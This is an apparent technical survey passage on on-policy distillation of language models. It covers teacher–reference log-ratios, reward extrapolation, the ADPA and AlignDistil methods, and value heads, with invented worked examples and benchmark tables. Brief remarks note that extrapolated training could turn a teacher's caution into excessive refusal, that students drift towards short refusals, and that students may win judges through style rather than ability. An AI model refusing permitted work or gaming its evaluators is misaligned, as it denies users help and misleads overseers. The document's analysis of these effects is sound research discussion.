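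With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student's average score over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 40.7%. The best earlier method for models with different tokenizers reached 35.9%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student improved from 48.8% to 52.0%. The Llama average includes a science test with four options per question, on which the student's score rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so some of that gain probably came from stating answers in the expected format. The larger gains on the AIME problems are better evidence that the method transfers reasoning between model families. Niu and colleagues' method removes one practical obstacle to using any strong open model as a teacher, but it doesn't remove the mismatch in style that Li and colleagues found even within families.

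### Adding an outcome reward

Adding a score for the final result to the log-ratio, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash, may fix several of these failures. Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both propose this combination, but neither group tested it. Li and colleagues suggest using the teacher's grades on short stretches of text and outcome rewards over longer ones.

The earlier example of 2x + 6 = 10, in which the student wrote a plus sign instead of a minus, shows what the combination gains and loses. If the student usually solves such problems 60% of the time, the failed response gets an outcome advantage of −0.60. With a weight of 0.5, each token's total is 0.30 lower than its log-ratio:

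| Token | Teacher's log-ratio | With the outcome term |
|---|---|---|
| "10", a sound step | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| "+", the wrong sign | −3.00 | −3.30 |
| "8", the wrong answer | −0.02 | −0.32 |

The wrong answer now receives a real penalty, as would each repeated phrase in a response stuck in a loop. But the sound first step is now penalized instead of rewarded, which is the kind of noise any shared score introduces. Giving the outcome term more weight corrects for more of the errors the teacher misses, but makes each update noisier. The term also requires a reliable way to check results, which is available in mathematics and programming but not in many other tasks.

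## Rewarding only what alignment training changed in the teacher

The log-ratio between teacher and student penalizes every difference between the two models. If the teacher prefers American spelling or numbered lists, the student loses reward for writing otherwise, although these habits have nothing to do with behaving as intended. A developer who wants to pass on only what alignment training changed in the teacher can compare the teacher with a reference model, ideally a copy of the teacher saved just before that training. Both versions have the same habits from pretraining, so these largely cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, leaving the effect of alignment training.

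Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed logo design. With invented probabilities, three tokens in the student's reply might compare as follows:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Teacher before alignment training | Log-ratio, teacher to student | Log-ratio, teacher to its earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour", a British spelling | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0 |
| "brilliant", flattery | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
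| "However", the start of a criticism | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | +1.10 |

On-policy distillation penalizes the spelling most and does not reward the criticism. Comparing the teacher with its earlier version gives no reward or penalty for the spelling, penalizes the flattery and rewards the criticism. In real cases, the ratio also includes unintended effects of alignment training, such as changes in the length of answers.

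### Distillation as reinforcement learning with a penalty

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation already contains this reward. Distillation maximizes the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the student's responses. Subtracting $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ from both terms changes nothing:

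$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right side is the standard objective for training on preferences, a reward minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's, and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1. The equation holds for any reference model, even one of a different size, because the reference cancels out. The ratio has the same form as the implicit reward of a preference-trained model, but it measures the effect of the teacher's alignment training only if the reference is the teacher before that training.

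Once the reward and the penalty are separate terms, a developer can give them different weights. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This amounts to distilling from a different teacher. *GFD-OPD* (2026), which adapts the idea to diffusion models, derives that teacher with its normalizing constant $Z(x)$:

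$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_T(y \mid x) \Big(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\lambda - 1}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the student's target is the teacher itself. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the target lies between the reference and the teacher. With $\lambda$ above 1, it lies beyond the teacher, in the direction from the reference to the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation.

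In training, each token's advantage is its ordinary log-ratio plus an extra term:

$$A_t = \big(\log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big) + (\lambda - 1)\big(\log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

Yang and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, which would push the student away from the teacher if a trainer used it as an advantage. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to the one above. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the three tokens in the logo example receive −2.48, −2.19 and +0.27. The flattery and the criticism now count for more, but the spelling penalty remains, because extrapolation adds weight to what alignment training changed without removing the pressure to copy everything else.

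To remove that pressure, a trainer can use the teacher's change as the whole reward and penalize drift from the student's own starting point, $\pi_0$, instead of from a version of the teacher. *D²-OPD* (2026) describes a method of this kind, Direct-OPD. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal student at each prefix is

$$\pi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(v \mid s) \Big(\frac{\pi_T(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

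This student would keep its British spelling, since the ratio for "colour" is 1, and would flatter less.

### Students that score higher than their teachers

Yang and colleagues first tested extrapolation with teachers of the same size as the student. The student was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, which answers without reasoning at length first. The teachers were two copies of it, one trained with reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. The reference was the student before training, so the log-ratio measured exactly what reinforcement learning had changed in each teacher.

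With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, accuracy and response length both fell between those of the starting model and those of the teacher, and both rose with $\lambda$. At 1, the student closely matched the teacher. At 1.25, it scored higher than the teacher. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with teachers that had trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 in mathematics and 300 in programming. The scores are averages over four mathematics contests and three programming benchmarks:

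| | Mathematics, original teacher | Mathematics, longer-trained teacher | Programming, original teacher | Programming, longer-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.0 | 51.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| Student, $\lambda = 1$ | 46.5 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| Student, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 48.0 | 52.2 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

One explanation is that the teacher had not finished learning, so going further in the same direction had the same effect as more reinforcement learning. The mathematics results fit this, since the student's lead over its teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3 when the teacher trained for longer. In programming, however, the lead grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2 points. Extrapolation was also quicker than continuing to train the teacher. A further 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the original mathematics teacher from 46.0 to 46.9, while 50 steps of extrapolated distillation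 brought the student to 48.0.

A student that learned from both original teachers at once beat each teacher on every benchmark in that teacher's subject. No other method in the comparison achieved this. A student of the longer-trained teachers nearly did the same, but scored 0.2 points below the mathematics teacher on one contest.

With extrapolation at $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and performance fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with misleadingly large log-ratios. If alignment training raised an irrelevant token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, extrapolation would multiply the teacher's probability for that token, before normalization, by 5.6 at $\lambda = 1.25$, by 32 at 1.5 and by 1,000 at 2. At $\lambda = 2$, the token could end up with about half of the total probability. *REOPD* (2026) criticizes scaling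 all tokens equally for the same reason, and adds that developers have to choose $\lambda$ anew for each training setting.

Extrapolated students also wrote longer responses, and the length kept growing with $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues suspect that a known bias of implicit rewards towards length is the cause. Extrapolation amplified this side effect along with the intended change.

Setting $\lambda$ above 1 has a further drawback for alignment, because it trains the student towards a distribution that no existing model produces. In ordinary distillation, the best possible student is a copy of the teacher, which developers can test before they start. With $\lambda$ above 1, a small shift towards caution that is acceptable in the teacher could become excessive refusal in the student, and tests of the teacher would not reveal it.

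### A larger teacher, and the choice of reference

Yang and colleagues then used a larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which has 30 billion parameters. They kept $\lambda$ at 1.25 and took the student's starting version as the reference. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament from 2025, with 32 attempts at each problem:

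| | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| On-policy distillation, $\lambda = 1$ | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| On-policy distillation, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 25.4 | 45.3 |
| Teacher | 59.7 | 59.7 |

Extrapolation improved both students' scores on all four contests, by between 0.5 and 4.3 points. However, it closed only about 6% of the gap that ordinary distillation had left between the 1.7-billion-parameter student and the teacher, and about 16% of the gap for the larger student.

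In this experiment, the reference is a smaller model, so the log-ratio in the reward includes everything that distinguishes a 30-billion-parameter model from a small one, as well as what the teacher's training changed. At the first update, the student and the reference are still the same model, so the advantage is $\lambda$ times the ordinary log-ratio. The penalty for "colour" in the logo example would grow from −2.48 to −3.11, and every other reward and penalty would grow by the same factor. If the reference were the teacher's earlier version, the extra term for "colour" would be zero.

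Yang and colleagues call this change of reference reward correction. They could not test it on the 30-billion-parameter teacher because they lacked its version from before reinforcement learning. Instead they used a 1.7-billion-parameter student and their own 4-billion-parameter teachers, whose starting version they had. Using the teacher's starting version as the reference instead of the student's improved the average in both mathematics and programming. This supports correction, but only for a teacher about twice the student's size. Correction also takes more compute, because the trainer has to run a second large model over every response. It also requires the teacher's earlier version, and many developers do not release the earlier versions of their models.

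### Training small models on a teacher's preferences

Separating the effects of alignment training from everything else matters more for preferences between chat responses than for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe that preference training helps small models less than large ones. In their preliminary test, training on preference pairs with DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, by 0.34. A 1.8-billion-parameter model gained 0.07, and a 500-million-parameter model lost 0.02.

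Their method, ADPA, has the larger model learn the preferences and the small one learn the resulting change:

1. Teacher and student both train on 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. A copy of the teacher at this point becomes the reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
2. The teacher trains on preference pairs with DPO and becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$.
3. The student writes a response $\hat{y}$ to each prompt in the preference data.
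4. The two versions of the teacher compute their probabilities for the possible next tokens at each position of $\hat{y}$, and the student trains on the difference.

With $y$ for the preferred response in the dataset, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y) - \gamma \sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s_t)}$$

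The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. The second term is the student's expected advantage according to the teacher, summed over the positions of $\hat{y}$ and weighted by $\gamma$. The inner sum covers many possible tokens, not only the one the student generated.

The second term has no penalty for drift. On its own, it would be highest if, at each prefix, the student put all its probability on the token with the largest log-ratio, however odd that token was. The fine-tuning term works against this. So does restricting the second term to the 50 tokens that the preference-trained teacher considers most likely, which excludes most of the junk tokens with huge ratios and tiny probabilities. The balance between the two terms still matters. When Gao and colleagues raised $\gamma$ above 3, a separate reward model gave the student's responses lower scores.

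The student writes its responses once, before this stage of training, so the two large models need to process them only once. But as the student changes, the stored responses become less typical of what it would write.

Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, DCKD, which trains the student to match the preference-trained teacher's probabilities on both responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

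This is forward KL with no reference model, so the student copies all of the teacher's habits. ADPA+ applies DCKD first and ADPA second.

### How the small models did

The experiments covered four students with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and teachers with 7 to 13 billion. The preference data came from two public datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. The comparisons included three methods that train the student directly on preferences (DPO, SimPO and WPO) and six earlier forms of distillation. GPT-4 compared responses to the prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, always with the ADPA student as the opponent, so a figure below 50% means that ADPA did better. These are the results for DPO-MIX-7K:

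| Student and teacher | DPO | Standard distillation | DCKD | ADPA+ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M, Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 37.1 | 38.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| Danube2-1.8B, Mistral-7B | 31.4 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B | 28.7 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 59.6 | 42.6 |

ADPA beat DPO and both simpler forms of distillation for every student. Its lead was smaller on HelpSteer2, where WPO won 48.7% of comparisons against the 1-billion-parameter ADPA student and DCKD won 51.1% against the 1.8-billion-parameter ADPA student.

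The last row contains a surprise. The 13-billion-parameter teacher won only 42.6% of comparisons with its own 7-billion-parameter student. MT-Bench gives a different picture:

| Student | Before preference training | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
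| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

Here the 7-billion-parameter ADPA student scored more than a point below its teacher and also below the DCKD student. ADPA rewards the student for moving in the same direction that preference training moved the teacher, and doesn't penalize it for going further. A student can therefore gain more of the style that a judge prefers without gaining more of the teacher's ability. This is the most likely explanation for the two results together, though Gao and colleagues did not test it.

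ADPA+ produced the student with the highest MT-Bench score on this dataset. It closed 7% of the gap to the teacher for the smallest student, and 25%, 33% and 59% for the larger ones. A detailed signal of the teacher's preferences doesn't give a very small model the capacity to follow them.

Scores on tests of general ability changed little. ADPA raised the 1-billion-parameter student's average over six benchmarks from 42.0 to 43.4. Most of the rise came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the score rose from 40.9 to 48.0. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 6.8% to 5.3%.

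### What happens without the reference

Gao and colleagues tested whether the reference mattered by removing it and training students towards tokens to which the preference-trained teacher gave high probability. In comparisons with students trained by the full method, these students won 31.6% of the time at 500 million parameters, 36.6% at 1.8 billion and 46.2% at 7 billion. Their MT-Bench scores were also lower at all three sizes, by 0.08 to 0.34.

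This is the most direct evidence that comparing a teacher with its earlier version helps in preference alignment. However, the version without a reference only maximized the average of $\log \pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$. Full on-policy distillation would also include the student's own $-\log \pi_\theta$, the part of reverse KL that keeps the student's choices varied, and might have done better.

The results also depend on how the student is trained on the difference between the two teachers. Gao and colleagues trained the 1.8-billion-parameter student to imitate only the token with the largest advantage at each position, which won 41.8% of comparisons with ADPA. Training it to match a probability distribution computed from the advantages won only 28.2%, because that distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary and left out the reference model's information about which tokens make sense at all.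 It was nearly uniform because the advantage includes the factor $\beta$, which was 0.05, so a token whose probability had doubled would get only 3.5% more weight than one whose probability had not changed.

Another test changed who wrote the text that the teachers scored:

| Source of the scored text | Win rate against ADPA, % |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 30.6 |
| Teacher's own responses | 30.5 |
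| Rejected responses in the dataset | 49.1 |
| Student's responses (standard ADPA) | 50.0 |

Gao and colleagues take this as support for training on the student's own text. But rejected responses, which the student did not write either, worked almost as well. Perhaps the student's text is useful because it contains mistakes, and the two versions of the teacher disagree most informatively about those.

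### Comparing a model with its opposite

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, reached the link between distillation and reinforcement learning before Yang and colleagues, from the side of preference training. They put the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model into the standard objective. If $\beta_0$ is the coefficient from DPO training and $\beta$ the weight of the new penalty, training becomes distillation at every token:

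$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \pi^* = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{\beta_0}{\beta}\, z_{\mathrm{dpo}} + \big(1 - \tfrac{\beta_0}{\beta}\big) z_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big)$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two models' logits at the prefix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The ratio $\beta_0/\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$, so a ratio above 1 is an extrapolation. The two objectives match exactly over a whole response only when the ratio is 1. Otherwise, each prefix has its own normalizing term, and the token-level loss does not account for how the student's choices affect which prefixes it reaches.

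AlignDistil makes two changes to this scheme, the first of which is to the reward. Implicit rewards generalize worse than those of an ordinary reward model, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second DPO model on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which teaches it to prefer the worse response. The reward is the log-ratio between the normal model and the reversed one, which gives a larger contrast than comparing the normal model with a neutral reference. *DreOPD* (2026) applies a related idea to flow-matching models, another type of generative model. It argues that a reference too close to the teacher gives a weak signal, so it deliberately uses a slightly worsened one.

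The other change replaces the constant ratio $\beta_0/\beta$ with a weight $\alpha_t$ that varies by token, because a constant extrapolates too far at some positions and not far enough at others.

The students were two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the preference data came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The baselines included DPO, SimPO, a token-level version of DPO, PPO with an ordinary reward model, and RTO, which gives PPO the implicit reward of each token. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the benchmark that adjusts win rates for length, AlignDistil beat DPO by more than six points. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarize Reddit posts and had a 72-billion-parameter model compare the summaries with those of the model before preference training:

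| Method | Average score from PPO's reward model | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| AlignDistil on the student's own responses | 2.46 | 92.5 |
| AlignDistil on existing responses | 2.28 | 92.8 |
| PPO | 2.22 | 87.7 |
| RTO | 1.98 | 90.8 |
| DPO | 1.67 | 85.7 |

AlignDistil scored higher than PPO even on the reward model that PPO had trained against. Writing new responses during training made almost no difference to the win rate.

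The reversed model appears to help. With it, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 19.45%, compared with 16.51% for the ordinary implicit reward. The reward also ranked pairs of test responses more accurately (71.3% versus 69.5%), about as accurately as a separate reward model (71.2%). The win rates are better evidence, because with 1,000 test examples the 1.8-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

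The results for the varying weight are harder to judge:

| Weight $\beta_0/\beta$ | Divergence from the DPO model | Average response length | Length-adjusted win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.2 | 2,332 | 18.40 |
| 1.5 | 20.7 | 2,973 | 19.49 |
| 2.0 | 34.5 | 4,434 | 25.17 |
| Varies by token | 23.0 | 2,424 | 21.16 |

A constant weight of 2.0 had the highest win rate, even after the adjustment for length. But as in mathematics, stronger extrapolation made responses longer, and those at 2.0 were almost twice as long as those at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues regard this as over-optimization and prefer the varying weight, which gained nearly three points over a weight of 1.0 with little extra length. Which result is better depends on how much one trusts the judge.

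### Finer signals or a larger teacher?

AlignDistil's gains cannot come from a larger model's knowledge, because the model that supplies its reward is no larger than the student. The gains therefore show the effect of token-level signals alone. In a test of training speed on 10,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues gave students the same reward in three forms. Training was slowest with one score for the whole response and faster with a score for each token the student wrote. Comparing the whole distribution at every position was more than twice as fast as scoring each token. They measured progress by the reward itself, so the test shows faster optimization rather than better responses.

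Gao and colleagues compared the quality of students trained with PPO using the same pair of large teachers. The students received the log-ratio either token by token or as a single sum at the end. Against ADPA, the students rewarded at each token won 40.0% of comparisons, and those rewarded only at the end won 27.7%. Since the teachers were the same, the difference comes from how finely the reward was divided. ADPA's lead over both is harder to interpret because ADPA also differs from PPO in using stored responses and averaging over many possible tokens.

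The evidence that a larger teacher helps is weaker. ADPA students beat those trained directly on the same preferences with DPO, but they also had token-level signals and trained on different text. Gao and colleagues did not run ADPA with a teacher of the student's own size, which would have isolated the effect of the teacher's size. ADPA's lead over DPO was greatest for the 7-billion-parameter student, whose teacher was less than twice its size, and smaller where the teacher was much larger. However, the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

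Yang and colleagues' results permit a closer comparison, because the same 4-billion-parameter student learned from teachers of two sizes, with the same mathematics problems and the same tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, $\lambda = 1$ | Student, $\lambda = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, the student after reinforcement learning | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| 30B, off the shelf | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

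The smaller teacher produced the better student, although that teacher scored almost 14 points lower and the student trained with it for half as many steps. This agrees with the earlier finding that a closely related teacher is easier to learn from than a stronger one. The comparison doesn't count the 500 steps of reinforcement learning that the smaller teacher needed first. Someone else had already trained the larger teacher, which may be the main advantage of using a larger one.

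Some methods need no separate teacher. *RISE* (2026) describes one that compares a model before and after a reinforcement learning update, extrapolates the change and uses the result to teach the same model. A developer may instead want a teacher from an unrelated model family, whose tokens differ from the student's. *CTPD* (2026) proposes a way to transfer preferences between such models and describes this case as almost unstudied.

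The clearest large gains are in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher for correct answers. The change in the teacher's probabilities therefore mostly reflects better problem solving, which the tests also measure. A preference-trained teacher shifts toward whatever responses were preferred by the people or models that supplied the comparisons, and another model then judges the student. If both that model and those who supplied the comparisons favor confident or long answers, the log-ratio rewards those qualities and the win rate rises with them. The preference experiments also used students of at most 7 billion parameters and teachers of at most 13 billion, and they measured general helpfulness rather than honesty or behavior when a model could gain by misbehaving.

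## What a value head on the smaller model does

A value head predicts, at every token, the reward still to come if the student writes the rest of the response. Most of the token scores described so far come from the teacher and don't measure how likely the student is to finish its own response well. Researchers call the network that predicts this future reward a critic. The head can be attached to the student itself or to a separate copy of it.

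### One number for every prefix

A language model computes its logits from a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that summarizes the prefix. A value head reads the same vector and outputs a single number. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use the simplest version, a weighted sum:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the end of the prefix $s_t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, describes the same construction, in which a layer with one output replaces the layer that produces logits. Some heads are larger. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) uses a small network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on top of a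 model with 280 billion parameters.

The value head computes a value for every position in one pass over a finished response. The value used as a token's baseline has to come from the hidden state just before that token. Otherwise it would depend on the token itself, and subtracting it would bias the gradient.

The head learns by regression. For a target $\hat V_t$, which the trainer holds fixed during the update, the loss is the squared error:

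$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big]$$

The simplest training target for the value head is the reward the student went on to receive. If a program grades the answers, that reward is always 0 or 1. But predicting the average minimizes squared error, so if the student succeeds from 70% of similar prefixes, the best prediction is 0.7. The student seldom writes the same long prefix twice, so the head has to generalize across similar ones.

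The critic's target also moves as the policy changes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the critic, which has to keep up with the policy, with the reward model, which stays fixed so that the goal is stable. A critic that falls behind can harm training. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, tracks the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant and negative for worse ones. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the critic's learning rate was ten times the policy's and +0.11 when it was twenty times. *T1* also trains the critic on a full pass through a set of tasks before the main run.

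### From values to advantages

Putting the critic's predictions into the earlier formula for the advantage, with a discount factor $\gamma$, gives the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 and the values are exact, $\delta_t$ is the token's true advantage. Real critics make mistakes, so PPO normally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which also counts later errors, with weights that shrink at a rate set by $\lambda$:

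$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies on the critic to predict all reward after the next token. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual remaining reward minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add variance to the gradient but not bias.

In the 300-token algebra solution from the introduction, a wrong sign at token 120 cuts the chance of success from 70% to 5%. Suppose one critic predicts the exact chance at every token, while another fails to detect the wrong sign and predicts 70% until the end.

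| Tokens | Exact critic, $\lambda = 0$ | Exact critic, $\lambda = 1$ | Critic that misses the error, $\lambda = 0$ | Critic that misses the error, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–119, sound | +0.10 in total | −0.60 to −0.70 each | +0.10 in total | −0.60 to −0.70 each |
| 120, the wrong sign | −0.65 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 121–300 | −0.05 in total | −0.05 to 0 each | 0, then −0.70 on the last token | −0.70 each |

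With $\lambda = 0$, the exact critic assigns almost all of the penalty to the wrong sign, while the faulty critic assigns all of it to the last token. With $\lambda = 1$, training penalizes the wrong sign whichever critic the trainer uses, but it also penalizes the correct opening.

Values of $\lambda$ in between are a compromise, and a fixed one suits long responses badly. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the error at token 300 counts for about two ten-millionths of its size at token 1, so the final outcome reaches the opening almost entirely through the critic's guesses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, therefore use a rule from earlier work that adapts $\lambda$ to the response length $H$:

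$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the actual outcome has a weight of about 0.14 at the first token of any long response. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the weight is about 0.51. The critic's training targets use $\lambda = 1$, so that it learns from real outcomes instead of its own predictions.

### On the student or on a copy

A value head on the student adds very little computation, because the student computes its hidden states anyway. The drawback is that the value loss also changes the layers that choose the tokens. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared the two designs directly, and policies with a separate value network earned clearly more reward. A separate network takes more memory, but it can start as a copy of the reward model, which has already been trained to score finished responses.

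Separate critics became the normal choice for PPO. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the typical critic as a copy of the language model with a value head, and *T1* also uses a full-size copy, so a "value head on the smaller model" often means a second small model. Sharing one network between the policy and the critic still makes sense when memory is short. The red-teaming work on a 280-billion-parameter model did this and froze the first 64 of the 80 layers.

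### When the student needs one

In on-policy distillation with a discount of zero, the value function predicts only the average reward for the next token. *KL for a KL* (2026) points out that the trainer can compute this average exactly from the two models' probabilities. In the earlier algebra example, the average was −0.97. Subtracting it as a baseline changes the rewards for a minus, a plus and any other token to +1.54, −2.03 and −0.64, which strengthens the push towards the right sign and reduces the large penalty on the plus. But the exact average requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and a trainer who has those can also compute the gradient at each prefix exactly, which leaves no sampling noise there for a baseline to remove.

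If tokens also earn credit for the teacher's later rewards, each token's signal includes the noise in those rewards. A critic that predicts them can remove part of this noise. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* explains that using the prediction as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but substituting it for rewards the student has yet to collect (bootstrapping) changes the average gradient unless the predictions are right. Neither use would fix the drift towards short, predictable refusals that Strauss and colleagues found with sequence-level training, because that drift is part of the exact gradient and even a perfect critic would reproduce it.

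Values also matter when several teachers grade the same prompt. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the ideal student for a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences. The student's probabilities at each prefix are the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and a value that covers all possible continuations. With a single teacher, this value is always 1 and has no effect. With two equally weighted teachers choosing between two final tokens, it is 1 if their probabilities match exactly and 0.6 if one gives the tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The ideal student therefore favors text after which the teachers' predictions are similar. Xiaomi's pipeline avoids this complication by assigning each prompt to one teacher.

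The strongest reason for a critic is an outcome reward. In the example of 2x + 6 = 10, the outcome term subtracted the same 0.30 from every token of a failed response, including the sound first step. A critic can replace that shared term with the change in the student's chance of success. Suppose the chance is 0.60 at the start, 0.64 after "10", 0.06 after the wrong sign and 0 after the wrong answer. With the same weight of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0$, the totals are:

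| Token | Teacher's log-ratio | With a shared outcome term | With the student's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10", a sound step | +0.18 | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| "+", the wrong sign | −3.00 | −3.30 | −3.29 |
| "8", the wrong answer | −0.02 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sound step regains its reward. The wrong answer again receives almost no penalty, because by then the solution already had almost no chance of being correct.

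Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, tested a related combination on 7-billion-parameter agents that do household tasks, shopping and science exercises in text-based simulations. Changes in value determined each action's credit, and a teacher's log-ratios divided that credit among the action's tokens. The teacher was a frozen, same-sized copy of the student that could also see what happened after the action. The agents succeeded 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points more often than agents trained with the method's predecessor. Removing the value-based credit lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Removing the teacher's division lowered it by 1.6 and 2.1 points on two benchmarks and made almost no difference on the household tasks. The method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the simulations as its predecessor, because the value head learned from extra continuations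 sampled partway through each task.

### A compressed copy of the larger model's judgement

The value head can learn to predict rewards that come from a large model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the reward model scores the student's finished responses and the value model learns to predict those scores from unfinished ones. The large model scores each response once, and changes in the value head's predictions show where in the response the expected score rose or fell.

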